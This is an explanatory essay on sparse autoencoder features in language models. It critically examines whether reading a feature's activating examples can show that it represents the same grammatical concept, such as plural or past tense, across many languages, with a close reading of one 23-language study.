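# Checking by eye whether sparse features mean the same thing across languages

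## Sparse features and how people read them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few active units in a large dictionary. Each unit in the dictionary is called a feature. Features are numbered but not named, so researchers usually work out what one stands for by collecting and reading passages of text that activate it, a practice called manual inspection. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings.

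Researchers often begin studying a feature by inspecting it. Some have also used inspection to support a stronger conclusion, that one feature represents the same grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, in many languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses inspection this way in a study of 23 languages. To judge whether inspection can support that conclusion, it helps to know what a feature is and what people look at when they inspect one.

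### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called its activation vector. This vector encodes whatever the model has computed so far about the token and its context. Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* on gemma-3-4b-pt, which has 34 layers and activation vectors of 2,560 numbers.

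The obvious way to read such a vector is one number at a time. Brinkmann and colleagues use "neuron" broadly, for any single position in the vector. Others reserve the word for the units inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. In either sense, a neuron often fires on things with no evident connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

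The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A network may have use for far more concepts than it has neurons. Since only a few concepts are present in any given passage, it can represent each one with its own combination of neurons, with some interference between them. But Bricken and colleagues also showed that mixed neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron.

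Researchers still commonly start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) do in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Work from late 2026 disputes how hard neurons are to read. In October, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In November, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

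### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE replaces the list of neurons with a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the notation of Brinkmann and colleagues, it writes an activation vector **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **b** is a bias, a vector that is the same for every token. Each **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length one that stays fixed after training. The number *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's value, which measures how strongly the feature is present on this token. On nearly every token, this value is zero for nearly all features. The last term, **ε**(**x**), is the error, the part the SAE failed to rebuild.

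As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose each activation vector has only two entries, the dictionary holds three features, and the current token is the French plural noun *maisons* ("houses"), with the vector (3.2, 0.9).

| Part | Direction | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | | | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Feature 1, "plural" | (1, 0) | 2 | (2.0, 0.0) |
| Feature 2, "past tense" | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.0, 0.0) |
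| Feature 3, "French" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Error | | | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Sum | | | (3.2, 0.9) |

The features "plural" and "French" both increase the first number in the vector. Someone who watched only that neuron would see it rise on English plurals and on French singulars and would call it polysemantic, but "plural" and "French" each have their own feature value.

The same vector has other decompositions, though. Features 1 and 2, at values of 2.6 and 0.8, would rebuild it just as well and would mark *maisons* as past tense. The training objective determines which decomposition is preferred. Standard training minimizes the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The values sum to 3 in the earlier decomposition and 3.4 in this one, so training favors the earlier one. A bigger dictionary might reduce the penalty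 further with a dedicated "French plural" feature pointing along (2.6, 0.8), which would need a single value of about 2.7. Whether an SAE learns one plural feature for several languages or a separate one for each can therefore depend on the dictionary size and the training text, as well as on the language model.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into sets of 512 to 131,072 features and studied a set of 4,096 most closely. Brinkmann and colleagues used a variant called a Gated SAE, which selects the active features separately from estimating their strength, because the penalty in the standard version distorts the reconstruction. No variant removes the error term, and as Qian and Scherrer point out, studying the features cannot reveal anything left in the error.

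The objective rewards a close reconstruction from few parts, and nothing in the procedure involves meaning. People add names like those in the table ("plural", "French") afterwards.

### What a reader sees

To inspect a feature, people read its activating examples, the stretches of text on which it fires. *DECODE* (2026) gives two simple cases. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to stand for mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to stand for misspelling. The misspelled words share no topic, so the reader has to notice their spelling.

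Displays highlight the words on which a feature fires, since a thirty-word passage contains many things besides the one that set the feature off. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, marks the span where the feature is strongest, uses a second mark for other tokens above a threshold, and leaves the remaining text unmarked as context. It instructs the judge to compare the marked spans and to give no credit for a description that fits only the topic of the sentence. This matters for grammar because ten news reports about elections will contain many past-tense verbs, but their tense is irrelevant if the highlights fall on "voters" and "ballot".

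Someone also has to choose which examples to show. The easiest choice is the top activating examples, the passages where the feature reaches its highest values in a large body of text. These tend to look consistent, but Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning when a reader sees only their highest activations. They therefore divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

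One feature from Bricken and colleagues shows how much the choice of examples can matter. It fires on text in Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activated it, 81% were in Arabic script, but the share was 98% at activations above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active. A reader shown only the strongest examples would therefore think the feature detects Arabic script almost perfectly, while one shown only the weakest would see mostly other text. The weak activations may matter less, because larger activations have a larger effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues had a strong case for this in their one-layer model but only heuristic arguments for deeper models.

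Sampling across the activation range has since become common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples for each feature plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. Each example shows the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it, so readers cannot see the cause if the feature depends on text further back than that.

### Labels and auto-interpretation

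After inspecting a feature, people normally give it a label, a short description of what they think it means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats any such label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, to be tested on text that wasn't used to write the label.

A dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so researchers now use language models for most of the labeling, a practice called auto-interpretation. In the usual pipeline, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model receives a small sample of texts from across the feature's activation range and writes a description of perhaps 10 to 20 tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave the explaining model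 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the words that activated the feature between delimiters and their activation strengths listed below. From passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", it produced a label beginning "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A second model then scores the label. In detection, it uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have words already marked, and it identifies which markings are correct. Labeling a million features this way cost about $200.

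The choice of examples affects these labels much as it affects a human reader. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone were concise and specific but fitted the weaker activations poorly, while labels written from the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative. *DECODE* adds that the models writing the labels are prone to producing descriptions that do not match what the feature does. Many people nevertheless see a feature's label first, because public directories with ready-made labels are now a common entry point for this kind of research, according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026).

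### The claim under examination

Brinkmann and colleagues first used statistical and causal methods to pick out features connected with grammatical concepts across languages. They argued that, because sparse features are easier to interpret than neurons, reading them is a qualitative way to check that a feature is relevant to the concept and not "related solely in some spurious correlational manner". They inspected a subset of their features and found many of them meaningful across languages.

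They were concerned about spurious correlates, which usually accompany a concept in the data and activate the feature in its place. Their argument against this possibility appears to be that a feature, unlike a typical neuron, responds to roughly one thing, and a person can see what that thing is by reading the feature's activating examples. The person would therefore notice if it only accompanied the concept.

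This argument needs features to be readable, and there is some evidence that they are. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on a scale that runs to 14 according to Cammarata. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12. However, the only rater was one of the paper's own authors, and the model had only one layer. Explanations also scored higher for being confident and consistent, but an explanation can be both while naming something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself.

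Suppose a feature fires on words ending in *-s*. Its examples would be full of plural nouns, such as "houses" and "friends" in English, *casas* and *amigos* in Spanish, and *maisons* in French. A reader could reasonably label it "plural nouns, several languages". Two kinds of words would show that the label is wrong. Words that end in *-s* without being plural, such as "bus" or the verb "runs", might appear among the examples if the sample were large enough. Plural words without the ending, such as "children" or Turkish *evler* ("houses"), would never appear, because the list includes only text on which the feature fires.

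The claim therefore breaks into three questions, and a favorable answer to one does not settle the others.

According to the critical survey, a grammatical feature that tracks its concept should follow the contrast in question when the vocabulary changes, whereas a feature for a particular word need not fire once that word is gone. A plural feature, for example, should fire on "children" as it does on "houses", but not on "child".

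The feature in the example above could detect plural nouns fairly well in Spanish but be useless in Turkish. Convincing examples from five languages are evidence only about those five, and only about the kinds of words the examples included.

Whether a person can tell that a feature means the same thing in two languages depends on the reader as much as on the feature. Someone who knows no Korean cannot see whether a highlighted Korean word carries the grammatical marking that the label mentions, and has to trust a translation or a gloss. What counts as a single concept is also partly a matter of choice, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe about neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Brinkmann and colleagues say, in listing the limitations of their own work, that language models probably divide the world into concepts differently from people, so a human explanation of a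 feature is likely to be biased and may predict poorly when the feature will fire.

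## A study that used inspection to confirm grammatical features in 23 languages

Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, performs well in many languages even though more than 90% of its training text was English. Brinkmann and colleagues suspected that it reuses one set of grammatical concepts across languages instead of learning concepts such as plural or past tense separately for each one. They tested this with classifiers and interventions, then read features as a further check. Their study is a favorable case for inspection because other methods had already tied the features to grammar before anyone read them.

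The study compared Llama-3-8B with Aya-23-8B in the 23 languages Aya-23-8B was designed for, including English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese.

### Dictionaries and probes

For each model, Brinkmann and colleagues trained an SAE on activation vectors from layer 16, the middle layer, using 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English text collection. Each SAE has eight features for every number in the activation vector, or 32,768 features for Llama-3-8B.

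An SAE trained on English might fail on other languages, so the researchers replaced the original vectors in Llama-3-8B with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability survived. A score of 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 means the result was as bad as setting the vectors to zero. Across nine languages, the scores included 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese, so the features leave out more of what the model computes about Chinese than about French. The score does not measure whether people can understand the features. The researchers think nobody can measure that without knowing the true features in advance.

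They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activation vectors. The training sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which each word is labeled with its grammatical properties. The concepts were values of case, gender, number, person, tense and polarity (negation), so past and present tense counted as separate concepts. They used only concepts labeled in at least six languages and trained a separate probe for each concept in each language. Each probe took as input the sum of the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence.

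### How attribution patching ranks features

To find the features that matter most to each probe, Brinkmann and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to a method called activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs" and "The dog". The researcher then repeats the first run with one component's value replaced by its value from the second, and measures how much some outcome changes. This change is the component's indirect effect. Measuring it exactly takes a separate run for every component, which is slow with tens of thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from slopes:

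$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \times (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *a* is the feature's value, which is *a*_clean on the first input and *a*_patch on the second. The outcome *m* is the probe's logit, the raw score that the probe converts into a probability. The fraction is how fast *m* changes as *a* changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has the value 2 on "The dogs" and 0 on "The dog", and that the plural probe's score rises by 0.4 for each unit of the feature. Removing the feature from "The dogs" would then change the score by an estimated 0.4 × (0 − 2) = −0.8.

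A single slope can mislead when the relationship between *a* and *m* is curved. The authors therefore used a more expensive version that takes the slope at ten points between the two values. For these probes, though, the relationship should be a straight line. The SAE and the probes use the same layer, so no part of the language model lies between them. If **w** stands for the probe's weights and *t* runs over the tokens in a sentence, the SAE equation gives

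$$m = \sum_i (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i) \sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) + \text{terms for the bias and the error}$$

The slope for feature *i* is **w** · **v**ᵢ, which measures how closely the feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights. A feature ranks high if it lines up well and its total value differs a lot between the two inputs. The ranking is causal in the sense that changing such a feature would change the probe's answer, but it does not show whether the language model itself uses the feature for anything.

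The probe's mistakes also affect the ranking. Training rewards a probe for using any difference between sentences with a concept and sentences without it, including differences other than grammar. For example, past-tense sentences are more common in stories and news reports than in instruction manuals. Sentence length could matter too, because the token vectors are summed and long sentences are more likely to contain a plural. A feature that fires on commas might then help to predict plurals, possibly in every language.

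### Overlap between languages

For each language and concept, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 features with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between languages as intersection over union, the number of features shared by the lists divided by the number of distinct features on them. The overlap reached about 50% for some concepts. Two languages with that overlap would share roughly 21 of their 32 features, whereas two lists drawn at random from the whole dictionary would usually share none. The results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, with a few exceptions such as negation.

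Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. Most concepts had several features that were influential in nearly all the relevant languages, and many more that mattered in only a few.

Features that merely reflect sentence length or style would probably recur across concepts as well as across languages. The authors measured overlap between concepts and found that it averaged only 13.9%, which limits how much of the result such features can explain. But the overlap varied widely between pairs, and singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features. The authors find this unsurprising, because many words mark both at once. French *il* ("he"), for example, is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. A feature that fires on *il* and its equivalents would help both probes without representing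 either concept separately.

### Removing the shared features

The next experiment removed features and tested the probes again. Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it made the top 32 for a concept in at least two languages. When they ablated all the multilingual features in Llama-3-8B, average probe performance fell to 61%. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter brought it down to 64%, nearly as far, with a fourth as many features removed. (The preprint of January 2025 gave 67% for the second figure.)

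Brinkmann and colleagues describe the result as "near-chance" in the abstract. If a probe answers yes or no and both answers are equally common, guessing would score 50%, so some information remained after the ablation.

The drop was to be expected, since the authors had picked these features for their effect on the probes. It is more informative that a quarter of the features caused most of the drop. However, the ranking used to choose that quarter combined the number of languages with the average strength of the effect, so the quarter would tend to include strong features as well as widely shared ones. In the published version, the authors add a comparison in which they removed only features specific to one language, and they conclude that the probes depend crucially on the most multilingual features.

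### Steering translations

Probes are classifiers that the researchers attached to the model, so these results don't show whether the features affect what the model writes. To find out, Brinkmann and colleagues raised the value of a single feature while Llama-3-8B translated sentences. They tested number, gender and tense in English, French and German, and number and tense in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the concept being tested, such as "The parent near the cars" and "The parents near the cars".

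The researchers set the chosen feature to a multiple of the highest value it had reached on 20 million tokens of text. They left the SAE's error term alone and changed only the latest token at each step, to keep the output from degenerating. They tried several multiples and used the one that worked best. They then ran the steered and unsteered translations back through the model without intervening, and checked whether the probe for the concept gave a different answer. Each setting had 64 examples.

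Steering a single feature often changed the probe's answer, though for some concepts it often did not. It rarely changed the answers of probes for other concepts, which the paper presents as evidence that the features are selective.

Brinkmann and colleagues also steered translations of ordinary sentences. In one of the preprint's examples, a Turkish sentence first came out as "The TV news is showing the white smoke". Raising the past-tense feature changed this to "A television news program showed a cloud of white smoke". The tense changed as intended, but "the chimney of the plant" also became "the reactor", a change that no grammatical probe would detect. In another example, raising a feminine feature made all three people in a German sentence grammatically feminine. Raising a singular feature in a translation from French to Spanish turned *dinosaurios* into *un dinosaurio* and made the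 matching verbs singular, but the subject *pocos* ("few people") and its verb stayed plural.

Steering also sometimes failed or produced degenerate text, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The feature values had to be tuned for each concept and language, and they typically had to exceed any seen in normal text. The paper also reports, though only anecdotally, that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model generated. It suggests that representing a concept and producing it may be different things.

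### What the inspection consisted of

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the inspection in one short paragraph. They do not report, there or in the appendices, how many features they read, who read them, which languages the readers knew, or how many features made no sense. They also do not say whether the readers knew which concept each feature was supposed to represent. A reader who knows that a feature came from the list for past tense will naturally look for past tense in its examples.

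The paper does illustrate two features from Llama-3-8B, the most multilingual ones for two common concepts. These are the text fragments in the preprint, with English translations added:

| Feature | Language | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31536, "Plural Nouns" | English | The teacher helped the students | |
| | German | Die Frauen haben | The women have |
| | Finnish | Taiteilijat ovat kokoontuneet | The artists have gathered |
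| | Indonesian | Lelaki-lelaki itu juga diekspor ke luar negeri | The men are also exported abroad |
| 10710, "Past Tense" | English | When Mary was in the bed, she | |
| | German | Als Sam im Park war, | When Sam was in the park, |
| | Finnish | Kun John oli koulussa parc, hän | When John was at school [parc], he or she |
| | Dutch | Toen James op het strand was, hij | When James was on the beach, he |

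The plural examples are good evidence that the feature does not just respond to a particular ending, because English marks the plural here with *-s*, German with *-en*, Finnish with *-t* and Indonesian by repeating the noun. The Finnish example is also a small test of generalization, because Finnish is not one of the 23 languages and played no part in choosing the feature. But the plural nouns are students, women, artists and men, so a feature for groups of people would fit the four fragments as well as a feature for plural nouns. An example with plural houses or ideas would help to tell the two apart.

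The past-tense examples are weaker. All four contain a past form of "be" (*was*, *war*, *oli*, *was*) and take the form "when someone was somewhere". They would look the same if the feature responded only to past forms of "be", or to clauses that set a scene. A verb such as "walked" or "slept" would have been more informative. The English fragment is identical to a template sentence from the paper's translation experiment, and the others follow much the same pattern, so they are probably not samples of the ordinary text on which the feature fires most strongly. The Finnish example also contains *parc*, which is not a Finnish word.

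The printed examples cannot rule out these alternatives, and readers have no record of the many other examples the authors presumably saw. The labels may still be right, and feature 10710 may well respond to past tense in general. The illustration does not include feature 22860, the one that mattered for gender in all 15 languages.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims on a web page about *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* than in the paper itself. On the web page, they write that inspection "confirms" that the features are "highly monosemantic", but in the paper they report only that "many" features in an unspecified subset are meaningful. The web page also describes the ablation as reducing the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties such as subject-verb agreement, although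 the experiment in the paper measured the probes' ability.

### Choosing the most readable features

Brinkmann and colleagues also used inspection to pick a feature for steering. They looked through the multilingual features for each concept and chose the one whose activations were "most interpretable". This is a sensible way to find a promising candidate, but it makes the chosen feature unrepresentative, and its clean examples are weaker evidence of what it means.

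Suppose 20 features all respond to something that merely accompanies past tense, and each has a 10% chance of producing a sample of examples in which every verb happens to be in the past tense. The chance that at least one of the 20 produces such a sample is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who reads all 20 samples and keeps the best feature will usually end up with a convincing one, even though none of them represents past tense. These numbers are invented, and real candidates that came through the probes are likely to be better, but the problem remains and grows with the number of candidates. Testing the chosen feature on fresh examples would be fairer, since those examples had no part in the choice.

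Steering provides some independent evidence, because a feature with tidy examples won't necessarily change a translation. But the study steered only its preferred features. Without results for less readable ones, we can't tell whether readability helped identify features that change translations.

Later research gives reason to doubt that what activates a feature shows how it affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, one of whom also worked on the 23-language study, measured the two separately. Both measures use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favors as the model's next word. The feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among these 20. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of these 20 tokens. Among 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of two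 Gemma-2 models, few scored high on both.

One feature studied by Arad and colleagues fired strongly on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Raising it moderately did not visibly change the topic, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of concept-related tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

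These findings apply only loosely to grammar. The input score counts matching tokens, so a plural feature that fires on thousands of different nouns could be easy to interpret and still score low. The grammatical features also came from a middle layer, and the middle layers of the Gemma models scored low on both measures. Still, clean activating examples seem to be weak evidence that a feature will steer well. Some failures in the translation experiment may therefore be due to how the authors chose their features, and choosing them based on output might have produced better results.

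Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025), in *TenseLoC*, instead used a fixed rule to choose features for tense in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the earlier study. They ranked features by how closely their directions matched individual tokens and, separately, by their weight in a probe for tense, then kept those that ranked high on both. This prevents researchers from picking whichever features look best. But Tumurchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that a feature spuriously correlated with tense can still pass if it does well in both rankings. They checked the remaining features against tense words such as "did", "does" and "will", so it is unclear whether a feature represents a tense or one of the words that mark it.

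They then steered the model with the features, which raised accuracy on an English fill-in-the-blank test of tense by up to 11%, with some transfer to German. Their dataset covered eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, but they had identified the features in English. The steering results support the view that such features can influence a model's use of tense, though German is closely related to English and so a fairly easy case for transfer.

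### Which conclusions depend on reading

Most of the measurements in the 23-language study don't depend on inspecting features by eye. The same features influence probes for the same concept in many languages, and the probes do much worse without them. Increasing one feature's activation can change the grammar of a translation while leaving most other grammatical properties alone. Inspection did affect which feature the researchers steered, but their interpretation of that feature had no bearing on whether the output changed.

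The names of the features are less certain. A probe can rely on something that only correlates with a grammatical concept, and if that correlate exists in many languages, a feature for it will be shared across them too. Overlap between languages therefore cannot show that a shared feature represents past tense rather than, say, storytelling. Steering narrows the possibilities, because a feature that changes "is showing" to "showed" has some connection with tense in the model's output. But steering does not reveal everything that activates the feature, and the study's test of side effects covered only the grammatical concepts for which it had probes.

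Brinkmann and colleagues relied on inspection for that remaining step, and their own warning about human bias applies to it. People who expect to find "plural" and "past tense" are likely to recognize them in a handful of examples. The paper's broadest conclusion, that the common language inside these models may consist of concepts rather than English words, depends partly on such recognition. Brinkmann and colleagues add that the concepts are probably biased toward the way English handles them, at least in models trained mostly on English.

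## What it means for a feature to track a concept

The label "Plural Nouns", which Brinkmann and colleagues gave to feature 31536, could describe when the feature fires or what the model uses it for. A claim about when it fires can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that the feature tends to fire on plural nouns, which is also true of a feature that responds to words ending in *-s*. The strong claim is that the feature fires on all plural nouns and nothing else, which is harder for a spurious correlate to satisfy.

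### All and only

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the strong version an exact form. They wrote it for neurons, but it works equally well for SAE features. A label *E* stands for a set of strings, ⟦*E*⟧, which contains everything the label refers to. The label is correct for a neuron or feature *a* on a set of test inputs *Q* if, for every input *q* in *Q*,

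$$a(q) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in [\![E]\!]$$

The set ⟦*E*⟧ is usually infinite. For example, the set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2001" but also "the year before 2002". A practical test therefore uses a few strings from the set and some from outside it, such as "pizza", that should not activate the feature. For grammatical concepts, the test items have to be words in context, because "runs" is a verb in "she runs" and a plural noun in "three runs".

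*Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are useful for, similarly defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

A feature that falls short of this standard can do so in two ways, and a two-by-two table keeps them apart. Suppose a reader has labeled the *-s* feature "plural nouns", and someone checks it on 1,000 words of English. The counts are invented:

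| | Plural noun | Any other word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 ("cats") | 60 (the verb "runs") | 150 |
| Feature is silent | 10 ("children") | 840 ("child") | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 60} = 60\% \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{90}{90 + 10} = 90\%$$

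The miss rate is 10%, the share of plurals that the *-s* feature misses. Many researchers call sensitivity "recall". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, scores SAE features by precision and recall on synthetic data, where the researchers know the right answers because they built them in. It also reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The *-s* feature has an F1 score of 0.72.

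Activating examples come only from the top row of the table. A random sample of twenty would include about eight words like "runs", which should be enough to show that the label is inaccurate, but no number of activating examples is enough to measure the sensitivity.

Suppose the same person checks 1,000 words of Turkish, which forms plurals with *-ler* or *-lar*. The feature misses all 100 plural nouns in the text. It fires ten times, all on singular words such as *otobüs* ("bus") and *ders* ("lesson"), so its precision and sensitivity are both zero.

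A combined score can hide this failure. If the test text consists of 19,000 words of English and 1,000 of Turkish, with the same proportions as before, the feature fires on 1,710 of the 2,000 plurals. That is a sensitivity of 85.5%, not much below the 90% for English alone. A claim about several languages therefore needs a separate table for each language.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test text. If the English test used 900 plural nouns and 900 other words, the feature would fire on 810 of the plurals and still on 60 of the others. Its precision would rise from 60% to 93%, although the feature had not changed.

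### Tracking a concept and using it

A feature could have perfect precision and sensitivity even if the model never used it. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued over how much an internal state must do to count as representing something. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the least demanding view, on which any state that carries information about something represents it. On this view, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are. Even the *-s* feature represents plural number in English, because a word that activates it has a 60% chance of being a plural noun, compared with 10% for a random word. Tracking a concept is a much stronger claim than carrying information about it, but both are claims about correlation.

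*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds a causal condition. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, removing a feature that represents plurality should make the model worse at choosing "were" over "was" after "the cats". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from Harding, who requires that a pattern of activity carry information about a property and that the system use this information to perform its task.

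In practice, a feature often meets only one of the two conditions. In the Gemma-2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, features in early layers tended to match the words that activated them but had little direct effect on the next word, while features in late layers showed the opposite pattern. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature whose interpretation suggested that amplifying it would make the model mention pigeons. When asked for an example of a bird, the model normally answered "hummingbird". With the feature amplified, it answered "American Robin", and amplifying the feature further did not change the answer.

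Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested more generally whether features whose labels predict their firing well have a larger effect on a model. They grouped features by how well the labels scored at this prediction, then removed one group at a time from a small language model. Removing almost any group had about the same effect on the model's ability to predict text. Only two groups, both with very high label scores, had a larger effect.

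### A test of 300 labeled neurons

Huang and colleagues tested both claims on neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. An OpenAI team had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The team scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or higher, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random.

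The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For the first, which tested whether the neuron fired when it should, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and dropped the wrong or ambiguous ones.

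The average F1 score was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real labels were informative, but they were far from accurate even though GPT-4 had rated this group highly. Among these 300, higher GPT-4 ratings did not go with higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1).

The paper's terms can confuse readers who know the usual definitions. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron, whereas the plural-noun table treats the feature as a detector of the concept. This swaps precision and sensitivity:

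| Quantity | Term in the paper | Term when the neuron is the detector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words fitting the label on which the neuron fired | Precision | Sensitivity | 0.64 |
| Share of the neuron's firings that fit the label | Recall | Precision | 0.50 |

The F1 score is the same either way. The figure of 0.50 depends on the researchers' mix of test sentences, so it doesn't estimate how often a firing would fit the label in ordinary text.

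Some of the errors followed a pattern. A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. It seems to have responded to something closer to "something that follows *on*", which days of the week often do. Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to big and major ones. Among 100 labels whose neurons had fired on words outside the label, the researchers found at least six where the neuron responded to opposites. Most of the errors, however, involved words with no clear relation to the label.

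To test the causal claim, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Suppose we run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set one neuron to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, it should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not rely on that neuron for the year in this task.

The researchers applied this test to large groups of neurons whose labels concerned the same broad concept, not to the 300 individual neurons. For one concept, plural inflection, the model had to continue "We saw the trees, which" with "were", and "The cats ran away because" with "they". For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer and swapped the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

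Ranking neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Ranking them by how closely each neuron's activity followed the concept's words worked much better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this second ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. But activity was a useful guide to causal importance only for hundreds of neurons together. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

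Later work has partly superseded these results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace causal pathways through a model. Tigges and colleagues described neurons in a modern Qwen model well enough for a judge to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Potts, who worked on the GPT-2 XL study, remains skeptical of the broader case for readable neurons. He regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

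The 95% figure comes from comparing random text with passages that activate a neuron. Huang and colleagues had already explained why random text is a weak test.

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

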